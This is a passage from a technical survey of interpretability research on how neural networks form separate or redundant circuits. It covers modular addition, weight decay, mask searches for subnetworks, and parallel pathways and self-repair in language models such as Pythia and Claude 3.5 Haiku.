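A single neuron isn't a usable module, though. In the version that He and colleagues analyze mathematically, a neuron computes the square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) and passes it to answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. Multiplying this out gives the desired wave plus unwanted terms that depend on φ. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel and the average is

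cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

That is the Pizza algorithm's score with its first factor squared. The module is the whole group of neurons with the same frequency, and removing some of them can disrupt the cancellation.

He and colleagues describe the frequencies within a neuron as competing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, describe each frequency as evolving independently. The two descriptions are compatible, because this competition is a race in which the runners don't interfere with one another. For one neuron and one frequency, let u, v and y be the strengths of that frequency in the weights from a, from b, and to the answers. Leaving out phases, Wang and colleagues' equations are

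du/dt = Cvy − λu, dv/dt = Cuy − λv and dy/dt = Cuv − λy,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. No other frequency appears in them.

If all three strengths are equal, C = 1 and there is no weight decay, a frequency that starts at strength x₀ grows to x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t. A frequency that starts at 0.10 reaches 2.0 at t = 9.5, while one that starts at 0.08 reaches only 0.33. A small head start is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. Weight decay adds a threshold, so with λ = 0.09 the first frequency grows and the second dies out.

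These equations hold only early in training, while the weights are small, and only if the training set contains every example with its correct answer. The network then assigns all answers about the same probability, so the error signal for one frequency hardly depends on the others. Once the logits are large, the shared loss couples the circuits, as it would any other modules. Separate circuits can therefore form almost independently, but their final strengths depend on one another.

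Modular addition does not always produce parallel circuits. In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained a small transformer to add the first five numbers of a list, each 0 or 1, modulo 2. The transformer first computed the sum modulo 6 and then reduced the result modulo 2, so the second step depended on the first.

### Three modules, none of them spare

The groups of neurons in He and colleagues' networks become visible only after some mathematical analysis. Liu and colleagues' method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, makes the modules visible in a plain drawing of the network. It penalizes long connections, but gradient descent can get stuck with a few that it can't shorten gradually. Every 200 steps, the method therefore also swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer when this reduces the penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections, so the network still computes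 the same function.

Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the possible pairs of numbers. The trained network looked like a tree with three roots, each a separate module. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle, and the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow tie. The network needs all three, since accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without the first, 29.33% without the second and 33.67% without the third.

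The modules contribute graded scores, and no pair of modules is reliable without the third. Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting is a little misleading, because if one of three reliable voters is lost, the remaining two still agree.

Near misses alone don't explain such a large drop. In the table for 7 + 9, any two of the waves still rank 5 first. But real circuits have blind spots and small errors, and with fewer waves the correct answer's lead may be too small to outweigh them. The penalty on connections probably adds to the problem, because it discourages parts the network doesn't need.

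Removing one of these modules doesn't remove a generalization either, because all three contribute to the same rule. The drawing shows that the modules are separate, but only the ablations show that the network needs all three.

### Counting circuits with the learning coefficient

In October 2023, a team at a hackathon in Melbourne approached redundancy from another direction, by measuring how many weights a network really has to get right. Suppose we choose weights at random and ask how likely it is that their loss is within a small amount δ of the best possible. As δ shrinks, this probability falls roughly in proportion to

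δ^(d/2),

and the exponent defines the *learning coefficient*. The number d acts as an effective dimension (some authors use d/2 as the coefficient instead). Weights that make no difference to the loss don't add to it.

Three toy losses show how it behaves. Let x measure how far one circuit's weights are from working, and y how far a second circuit's are.

- If the network has only the first circuit, the loss is x² and d is 1.
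- If the network needs both circuits, the loss is x² + y² and d is 2.
- If either circuit is enough, the loss can be x²y², which is zero as soon as x or y is zero. Here d is again 1, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor.

Adding a third or fourth sufficient circuit to the last case leaves d at 1. We can't get this from the Hessian, because all the second derivatives of x²y² are zero when both circuits work, which suggests a dimension of zero.

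The team estimated the coefficient by randomly moving the weights of trained networks around their final values and measuring the loss. With p = 53, training runs produced between four and seven circular circuits, but the estimates were all within about 10% of one another. If every circuit had been necessary, we would expect the coefficient to be about 75% higher with seven circuits than with four.

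Their explanation resembles the third toy loss. Each circuit, or perhaps each small set of circuits, works in its own region of weight space. The trained network sits where these regions intersect, and the coefficient there equals that of a single region. They also found that the estimates grew as about 8p, whereas in theory a single circuit needs only 4p. They suggested this may be because a solution needs at least two circuits to be good enough.

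The team found that the loss of a network with several circuits was significantly better than the product of its parts, so the circuits do something together that x²y² leaves out. That may be the effect seen in the table for 7 + 9, where each wave rules out the others' near misses. They also expected the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of weight decay. Their networks with primes above 50 hadn't fully converged, so p = 53 was at the edge of what they could measure well.

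The result suggests redundancy, but only indirectly, because the estimate comes from the shape of the loss rather than from disabling circuits. It also appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' ablations, in which every module was necessary. That may well be because the two sets of networks were trained differently.

### How weight decay creates spare circuits

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives more direct evidence. An *algorithmic core* is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is sufficient and necessary for a task. To find the core, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activity varies a lot across inputs and strongly affects the output. Schiffman doesn't need to know in advance what the network computes to use this method.

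Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. Their cores formed at about the time the networks began to answer new problems correctly, and each core performed a set of rotations, one for each frequency. The three networks used different frequencies, and each already used more than one, although one would have been enough.

With ten times as much training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of frequencies approached 26, the maximum for p = 53. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number Schiffman had to remove to make the networks fail at it rose sharply. The networks had spread the same computation over many interchangeable circuits. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had learned to generalize, the cores stayed small.

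It may seem odd that a penalty on large weights should produce more circuits. The reason is that weight decay penalizes squares. Suppose the network needs a total margin of 2, and each circuit adds a margin equal to its strength. One circuit of strength 2 costs 2² = 4, two circuits of strength 1 cost 2, and ten circuits of strength 0.2 cost only 0.4. Schiffman's version gives each frequency k a strength α_k and minimizes

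Σ α_k² subject to Σ α_k(1 − cos(2πk/p)) ≥ δ,

where δ is the margin the network needs. The best solution uses every frequency. The formula is a simplification, since it assumes that the circuits occupy nearly perpendicular directions in weight space, and its margin compares the correct answer only with its immediate neighbor.

The same arithmetic may explain why Liu and colleagues' modules weren't redundant. Their penalty depends on the absolute size of each weight, not on its square. One circuit of strength 2 therefore incurs the same penalty as ten of strength 0.2, so dividing the computation among more circuits doesn't reduce the penalty, and the extra connections may well increase it. This comparison is rough, because a circuit's strength depends on weights in several layers, but it fits the evidence that the amount of redundancy depends on how a network is trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered*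 (2026) adds to that evidence. It removed the strongest frequencies from networks trained on addition modulo 31 and found that an "equalized" network depended on more of them than the reference network did.

Such redundancy makes a behavior harder to remove, because disabling one circuit late in training would change little. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay soon after a network has learned its task, while the core is still compact.

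Schiffman found a similar gap between what is sufficient and what is necessary in six language models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (2024). Each test sentence introduces two people and then repeats the name of the one who gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word was sufficient for the task, but removing it left the behavior mostly intact. Schiffman then looked for cores at both the repeated name and the last word. A total of 6 to 51 dimensions was enough to perform the task, while disrupting it took 16 to 143. The two cores weren't parallel modules, because the state of the first largely predicted the state of the second, and reversing either one alone made the model choose the wrong name.

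## Searching trained networks for subnetworks

Researchers could recognize the circuits for modular addition because they knew the mathematics behind them. Most rules have no such mathematical description, but we can still test whether some part of a trained network follows a given rule by itself. Testing every part is impractical, since there are about 280 trillion ways to choose which of 48 components to keep. Researchers therefore use gradient descent to find the part.

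### Learning which weights to keep

The method uses a *mask*, a list with a 1 for every component to keep and a 0 for every component to remove. The network's own weights stay frozen, so training can change only the mask. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, learned masks over individual weights as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
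2. Give each weight a trainable number l, and keep the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^−l). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Draw masks at random with these probabilities, run the masked network on one subtask, and adjust the numbers to lower the loss. A penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers pushes every probability down.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

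The penalty should remove every weight that the subtask doesn't need. The final mask contains only 0s and 1s, because values in between would rescale the weights, and training could then build a new function instead of finding one that the network already had. Csordás and colleagues masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than pass both signals along.

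In their double-addition task, a network receives four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum has its own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for one sum and then inverted it, which removes only the weights the mask had kept. If the sums use separate weights, the network should lose the ability to compute that sum but still compute the other.

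They tried this on a feedforward network, which processes its input in a single pass, and on an LSTM, which processes it over several steps. The table gives the accuracy on each sum, and random guessing would score 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All but the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
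| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All but the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM shows a nearly perfect double dissociation, and each mask is sufficient and necessary for its sum. In the feedforward network, about a fifth of the answers stayed correct after the weights that were supposed to compute them were removed, probably because the network had redundant weights for each sum. The penalty encourages a mask to leave out redundant weights, so the inverted mask keeps them.

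The network learned addition separately for each pair, although the two sums are the same operation. It did so even when the researchers presented the pairs one at a time, which would have let a single adder handle both. Separate mechanisms can therefore indicate a failure to reuse a solution, even when the rules are the same.

Csordás and colleagues found more sharing in a task where the network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the operations are. The digit rule and the pattern rule depend on the same pixels and affect the same logits, so by this reasoning we should expect them to share weights at both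 ends of the network.

How much the addition and multiplication masks overlap also depends on the measure used. The multiplication mask contained 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. If it included every weight in the addition mask, dividing the number of shared weights by the number that appear in at least one mask would give only 26%. Dividing by the size of the smaller mask would give 100%, correctly showing that one mask contains the other. Csordás and colleagues reported both measures, and the second is more useful when one rule might be built on another.

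They acknowledged that inverting a mask is useful only when the two rules use entirely separate sets of weights. If the rules share a few essential weights, removing the weights in one rule's mask also breaks the other rule, and the result looks the same as if they shared all their weights.

In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights whose removal sharply lowered accuracy on a single class. Hod and colleagues had rarely seen such selective damage when they disabled clusters of neurons. The two results are compatible because the first study used masks to search for the weights that a chosen function needs, while the second grouped neurons without regard to function.

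### Two rules from ambiguous data

The subtasks in these experiments had either separate inputs or an instruction specifying which operation to perform. When the training data fits both rules, training a mask on it doesn't select for either one. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) solved this by learning the masks with a few examples on which the rules give different answers.

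Small transformers were trained from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "don't") to the front. The *hierarchical rule*, which is correct, moves the main verb's auxiliary instead. In the training questions, both rules always moved the same word. They move different words in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

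Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word of each question. On the unfamiliar sentences, a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. They looked inside a network partway through training that scored 30%, which is difficult to interpret from the outside. It had six layers of eight attention heads, and they learned a mask over these 48 heads in three ways:

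- A mask learned from the ambiguous training data removed about 80% of the heads. The remaining network still did well on familiar sentences and scored 23% on unfamiliar ones.
- A mask learned from 100 of the unfamiliar sentences, with correct answers, left a subnetwork that scored 100%.
- A mask learned to do well on the training data and badly on those 100 sentences left a subnetwork that scored 0% on unfamiliar sentences and 100% on familiar ones.

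The same frozen weights could therefore implement either rule, depending on which heads were active. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the search throughout training, they first found the linear subnetwork at about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one at about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. They could still find both for most of the remaining training, even as the full network's answers moved toward the hierarchical rule. The searches gave similar results on two other grammatical tasks.

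To check whether the masks had created these rules instead of finding them, Ahuja and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with random weights, and all three failed. Choosing among 48 heads is therefore not enough to produce either rule from random weights. But a trained network has detectors for words and phrases that a random one lacks, and a mask might combine them into a rule that the full network never used. The random-weight test is a weak control for this possibility.

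Ahuja and colleagues ran a stronger control by changing the training data. They added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000 and trained new networks. These networks also learned about words and phrases, but the search for a linear subnetwork now failed, even with 128 combinations of settings. When they added examples that fit only the linear rule, the search for a hierarchical subnetwork failed instead. The results of the mask search therefore depended on whether the data was ambiguous, which would be surprising if masks could assemble either rule from general-purpose parts.

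### Coexistence without separation

These experiments show that two rules can coexist in a network, but not that they have separate mechanisms. Suppose one head finds the auxiliaries in a sentence, a second favors the first auxiliary, and a third favors the main verb's auxiliary. Keeping only the first and second heads gives the linear rule, and keeping only the first and third gives the hierarchical rule. Each subnetwork would score perfectly on its rule, even though both use the same head to find the auxiliaries.

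Ahuja and colleagues showed which heads each mask kept, but they based their case for coexistence on accuracy rather than on how much the subnetworks overlap. The masks could remove only attention heads, so both subnetworks contain all of the network's ordinary neurons. The two rules could therefore move information between words differently but process it with the same neurons. A subnetwork that scores 0% might also contain a weak hierarchical rule that would show up only in the logits.

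Still, removing some heads raised the score from 30% to 100%, so the network didn't need those heads to apply the hierarchical rule, and some of them must have been contributing to the wrong answers. This alone is evidence that one can weaken the linear rule while keeping the hierarchical one, at least well enough to change the answers.

### A better rule that needs the crude one

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, also found subnetworks with different rules, but reached a different conclusion about how the rules are related. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on the standard data for this task with the crude rule that a sentence follows from another if it repeats the other's words. A separate test set contains pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor advised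 the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor."

Bhaskar and colleagues learned masks that could remove BERT's attention heads, of which there are 144, and its blocks of neurons, but the masks removed only heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and trained the masks so that the remaining network would reproduce the full model's predictions on ordinary data. They ran this with 12 different random seeds.

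When the masks removed half of the components, every subnetwork's accuracy on ordinary data stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full model's, but the subnetworks differed greatly on the harder tests. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". One subnetwork did well on these pairs and poorly on pairs with the subject and object swapped, while another did the reverse. When the masks removed 70% of the components, accuracy on ordinary data was still about 75%, but nearly all the subnetworks followed the crude rule.

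The results so far resemble those of Ahuja and colleagues, but the subnetworks had more heads in common than one might expect if the crude and better ones were separate. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed completely on the harder tests. If heads had been chosen at random for the 12 sparsest masks, the expected number common to all 12 would have been 0.00008. Four of the nine attended to words that appear in both sentences, which is the information the crude rule depends on.

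Bhaskar and colleagues then removed heads from the full model. If the two rules were separate, removing heads that serve the crude rule should have improved accuracy on the harder tests, because the crude rule gives the wrong answer there. Removing some of these heads lowered accuracy instead. Removing one head in an early layer cut accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing it together with two other early heads cut that accuracy to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. Removing a single head outside the core lowered accuracy on the swapped pairs by only 0.5 points on average.

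The simplest explanation is that the better rule uses the output of these heads. To detect that two sentences use the same words in different roles, a model first has to detect that they use the same words. Later heads could then compare the roles and correct the crude rule's answer. This serial dependence means that the crude rule's heads aren't a module one can remove to make the model more reliable.

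How the model developed during fine-tuning supports this explanation. The subnetworks already contained the same nine heads just before the model began to do well on the harder tests. As the model improved, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on those tests grew. In Merrill and colleagues' grokking experiments, by contrast, the equivalent subnetwork shrank as one solution replaced another. BERT seems to have added heads to its crude solution instead of replacing it.

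Bhaskar and colleagues also reported that removing the three heads together did more damage than the separate removals would suggest. This is true for only two of the four tests:

| Test | Accuracy of the full model | Sum of the three separate drops | Drop with all three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 75.8 points | 83.1 points |
| Prepositional phrase in the sentence | 73.5% | 59.9 points | 62.4 points |
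| Clause after "if" | 33.0% | 21.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 33.4% | 40.9 points | 28.7 points |

The joint drop is modestly larger than the sum in the first two rows and smaller in the other two. In the last row it has to be smaller, because accuracy can't fall by more than 33.4 points. Joint damage measured in accuracy is also poor evidence of dependence, as the example with two separate modules showed. The argument for dependence is based instead on the direction and size of the drops.

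The better rule depended on the three heads, but the crude rule seems to have survived their removal. An accuracy of 3.6% means that the model labeled over 96% of the swapped pairs as following from each other, as the crude rule would. The model may have other ways of detecting repeated words, or it may generally tend to answer that similar sentences follow from each other. Either way, this is only half of a double dissociation, because no removal eliminated the crude rule and preserved the better one.

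Some of the later heads in the core seem to favor the crude rule. Removing one in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs from 33.0% to 41.1% and on the "believed" pairs from 33.4% to 38.7%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 1.8 points. The two rules may therefore share early heads and compete in later layers. Singh and colleagues found strategies in small transformers that similarly shared some heads and competed, but the shared heads were the later ones.

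A path test would be more direct than removing the three early heads, because the later heads may have failed only because the removal gave them unusual input. But that explanation would also have to account for why accuracy on ordinary data barely changed.

The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Word overlap helps in judging whether the words have changed roles, but knowing which auxiliary comes first helps little in finding the main verb. The masks also had different purposes, since Ahuja and colleagues searched for subnetworks that followed a chosen rule, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues searched for ones that imitated the full model. Counting the heads that Ahuja and colleagues' subnetworks share, and removing them from the full network, would make the results much easier to compare.

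### What a mask can invent

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. Suppose a neuron adds up four inputs with the random weights 0.62, −0.35, 0.81 and 0.37. When all the inputs are 1, the output is 1.45. If we want an output of 1, we can keep only the first and last weights, which gives 0.99. The neuron now computes a different function, even though no weight has changed. With thousands of weights to choose from, a mask could approximate many different functions.

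The risk grows with the number of choices in the mask. A mask over 48 heads has 48 yes-or-no choices, far too few to store the answers to the 10,000 unfamiliar sentences in Ahuja and colleagues' test. It can only select among behaviors that combinations of whole heads already produce. A mask over every weight has far more freedom. Bhaskar and colleagues chose to remove whole heads partly because earlier work had shown that removing individual weights can produce subnetworks that behave completely differently from the original.

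Even a subnetwork that gives the right answers may not use the right rule. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka then used some sentences of the test type to learn a mask over individual weights, and the resulting subnetwork translated 91.4% correctly.

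Kumon and Yanaka then erased particular grammatical information from the subnetwork's internal activity, so that no linear classifier could recover it. When they erased all information about how words group into phrases, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the subnetwork did use grammar. But when they erased only information about phrases that describe indirect objects, accuracy fell much less. A proper grammatical rule would need that information, so the subnetwork must have had another way to get many answers right.

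This other solution appeared early. Accuracy without the erased information changed little after about 200 of the 500 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork continued to improve. The subnetwork thus seems to have combined an early shortcut with a grammatical rule that developed more slowly. Selecting a mask for correct answers does not favor separating two mechanisms that both produce them, so the original problem of ambiguous data recurs. The subnetwork is also hard to call a small module, since it kept roughly half to two thirds of the weights in most layers.

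### What a mask can miss

A failed search is also hard to interpret. Ahuja and colleagues trained some networks with only one head in each layer, and on average found neither the linear nor the hierarchical subnetwork. These networks still followed the hierarchical rule about 70% of the time, more often than networks with four heads per layer. With one head in each of six layers, there are only 64 possible masks. The rules may have existed in those networks but shared heads, so masking whole heads couldn't separate them. Ahuja and colleagues left the question open.

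As with SPD and VPD, a size penalty can lead a mask to keep only one of two redundant circuits. Learning several masks from different random seeds, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, makes finding both more likely.

Simpler pruning methods are even more vulnerable to redundancy. They often remove each component alone, record how much the loss changes, and delete the components whose removal changed it least. Two circuits that can replace each other both look unimportant, so the method may delete both. Learning a mask avoids this particular mistake because it evaluates many removals together.

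### Skills without a location

Both learned masks and simpler pruning assume that a skill occupies some components more than others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this by trying to keep one skill and delete another. In its artificial task, the network receives a string of ones and zeros, with extra digits that indicate which groups of three digits to count. A simple skill is reporting whether one particular group contains an odd number of ones. A combined skill is reporting whether three groups together contain an odd number.

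The combined skill appears to build on the simple ones. In a version with four groups of four digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined skill when training also included the simple skills. None of the 40 learned it when trained on the combined skill alone, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggested that the networks first work out the answer for each group and then combine the answers. Deleting the simple skills from such a network would therefore destroy the combined one.

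To study unrelated skills, they trained networks on two combined skills that used different groups of digits. They then removed the neurons that mattered least for one of the skills and retrained the network, but too briefly to teach a combined skill from scratch. Any skill that returned must therefore have partly survived the pruning. When they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the chosen skill, they could often still recover some of the other one.

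The amount of entanglement varied greatly between random seeds. In some networks, pruning for one skill reliably deleted the other. Networks with the same design and training data can therefore differ in whether their skills are separable, so we can learn little about the others by searching just one. The skills used separate input digits but shared an output, which places this result between Csordás and colleagues' separate sums and their more entangled arithmetic operations.

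Michaud and colleagues also looked for neurons specialized for Python code in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much each neuron mattered for predicting Python code, removed the least important ones and retrained the model on Python. After moderate retraining, the model did no better than one from which they had removed neurons at random. They concluded that the features needed for Python probably aren't confined to a set of "Python neurons", or at least not to one that their method could identify.

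This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that disrupting some neurons damaged one domain much more than others. But Han and colleagues measured the damage immediately, while Michaud and colleagues measured it after giving the remaining neurons time to adapt. Some neurons could be important for Python and still be easy to replace. Michaud and colleagues also used a crude pruning method, ranking neurons by a linear estimate that matched the effects of actual removal only moderately well. They cautioned that better methods might separate skills more successfully. They also didn't measure what the pruned language models could still do outside Python.

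### A simple rule under complex predictions

The clearest parallel to Bhaskar and colleagues' result in a larger model concerns the simplest way to predict text. A *bigram* rule predicts the next token from the current token alone, ignoring everything before it. After "New", for example, it would give "York" a high probability. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for this rule in language models from 2019 and 2023 with up to a billion parameters. They froze each model and learned a mask over most of its weights, minimizing

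(error in matching the bigram probabilities) + λ × (share of weights kept),

where λ controls how strongly the search favors small subnetworks.

The search worked in every model. In Pythia 1B, the largest, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that convert tokens to and from the internal representation) was enough to approximate the bigram rule. Chang and Bergen measured the match by correlating how unlikely each token was under the subnetwork with how unlikely it was under the bigram rule. The correlation was 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The match stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size, so the subnetworks made up a smaller share of larger models. The first layer's block of neurons held the largest share of the subnetworks' weights.

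Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that closely followed the bigram rule even in models with random weights, particularly when they gave those models the trained weights for converting tokens. This suggests that a mask over individual weights could have created the rule instead of revealing one the model had already learned. Finding a bigram subnetwork in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

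Chang and Bergen ran two further tests that strengthen the case. They first trained another mask to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. They also removed the bigram subnetwork from the full model, which then only repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

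If a language model had one module for bigram predictions and a parallel one for predictions that use more context, the second should have survived the removal of the first. It didn't, which suggests that the more complex predictions depend on the bigram subnetwork, as BERT's better rule depended on the heads that detect repeated words. But Chang and Bergen showed that a model's first layer converts its representation of the current token into a form much closer to a prediction of the next one, and that the bigram subnetwork reproduces much of this conversion. Later layers may need their input in that form whether or not they use the bigram prediction. In both cases, one couldn't remove the simple rule and keep the complex ones.

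The subnetwork also became harder to isolate as training continued. In Pythia 1B, the best subnetwork of 500,000 weights had an estimated correlation of 0.949 with the bigram rule early in training and 0.919 at the end. Chang and Bergen suggested that the model had partly reused those weights for more complex predictions. If so, the best time to find and adjust a simple rule may be soon after the model has learned it. Schiffman also found the most compact cores in modular addition at that stage.

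None of these mask experiments used a model with more than about a billion parameters, and Kumon and Yanaka's transformers were much smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar patterns in two other language models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warned that models with 7 billion or more parameters might generalize differently. Larger models are harder to test partly because a mask over individual weights requires one trainable number for every weight it covers. Masks over attention heads need far fewer, but they can't separate rules that share the same heads.

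## Parallel pathways and self-repair in language models

A mask shows what part of a network can do by itself, but not what that part does when the whole network answers a question. To study its role in the whole network, researchers measure what each component adds to an answer, change some of the components' outputs while the model is running, and run the rest of the model on the changed outputs. This method also works in larger models than those in the mask experiments.

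### How a recalled fact adds up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how a model completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It used 106 prompts and mainly one model, Pythia-2.8b (2023), which has 2.8 billion parameters.

The step that turns a transformer's running total into logits is nearly linear. Applying it to one component's output gives the amount that the component itself adds to each logit, which is its *direct effect*. An attention head's output is a sum over the words it reads from. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore split each head's direct effect into a part that came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part that came from the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four mechanisms:

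| Mechanism | What it raises | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Answers of the requested kind, such as Italy and Spain | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| Blocks of neurons | Answers of the requested kind | 30% |

The output of subject heads depends little on the question. When the question was which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raised the logit of "basketball".

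Chughtai and colleagues concluded that no mechanism is reliable alone. Relation heads and neurons raise the logits of many countries without raising the right one more than the rest, and subject heads raise the right answer along with other facts about the subject. If the subject heads add 3 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 3 to those of Italy and Spain, either mechanism alone produces a tie. Together they add 6 to Italy and 3 each to Rome and Spain, which makes Italy about 20 times as likely as either of them.

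How much each mechanism matters depends on the question. For questions about an athlete's sport, removing the direct effect of the relation heads raised the loss by 254%, while removing that of the subject heads raised it by only 17%. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, the increases were 11% and 191%, respectively.

The design of a transformer nearly guarantees that the contributions add up, so finding that they do is not surprising. The mechanisms are independent only if one's contribution stays the same when the others change. Chughtai and colleagues tested this for relation heads by replacing the outputs of the top five with their outputs for a different subject. Performance didn't fall on average on sports questions, and the effect on country questions was slight. Relation heads in this model therefore hardly depend on the subject. A few subject heads, however, did depend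 somewhat on the relation, paying more attention to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city.

The separation was weaker in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b (2023). One of its relation heads raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it read only from the relation's words. When the researchers blocked information from the subject from reaching those words, the head raised the same sports for everyone. An earlier component had evidently copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", where the relation head read them. This is serial dependence, and Chughtai and colleagues expected larger models to have more sophisticated circuits of this sort.

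### Two routes to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons made of 30 million features. These features are easier to interpret than the neurons, and most are inactive on any given prompt. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph* of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. Extra nodes in the graph represent whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

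In the graph for one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route that associates Dallas with Austin directly.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely intact. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

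These results are good evidence for the two-step route, and for separate paths that determine the state and the kind of answer. They provide less evidence about the shortcut, because suppressing Dallas removes the starting point of both routes and so can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to disable Texas alone and measure how much of Austin's logit remains. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the two-step route can outweigh the shortcut, at least when California is activated strongly enough.

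The Dallas question resembles the digit-and-pattern task, because either route could give the right answer. In Lindsey and colleagues' addition example, the model needs both of its parallel paths. One estimates the sum and the other finds its last digit. For 47 + 25, if the first path favors every number from 68 to 77, only 72 also ends in 2. Removing either path wouldn't leave a complete rule for addition.

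In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model planned a rhyme before writing the line that contained it. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected parallel paths, with features for rhyme and features for meaning combining at the last word. Changing the "rabbit" and "habit" features altered the last word, but only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

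We can't tell from attribution graphs how common parallel paths are. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also keeps each head's attention fixed at its value in the original run, so it would miss behavior like that of the subject heads in Pythia, which attended more to the subject when the question required it.

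### When other components make up the loss

Chughtai and colleagues removed only direct effects because when researchers disable a component and let the model continue, later components often make up for part of the loss. This is called *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022). Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Without self-repair, the correct answer's logit should fall by at least the layer's direct effect on it, and by more if later layers need the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the loss in the logit.

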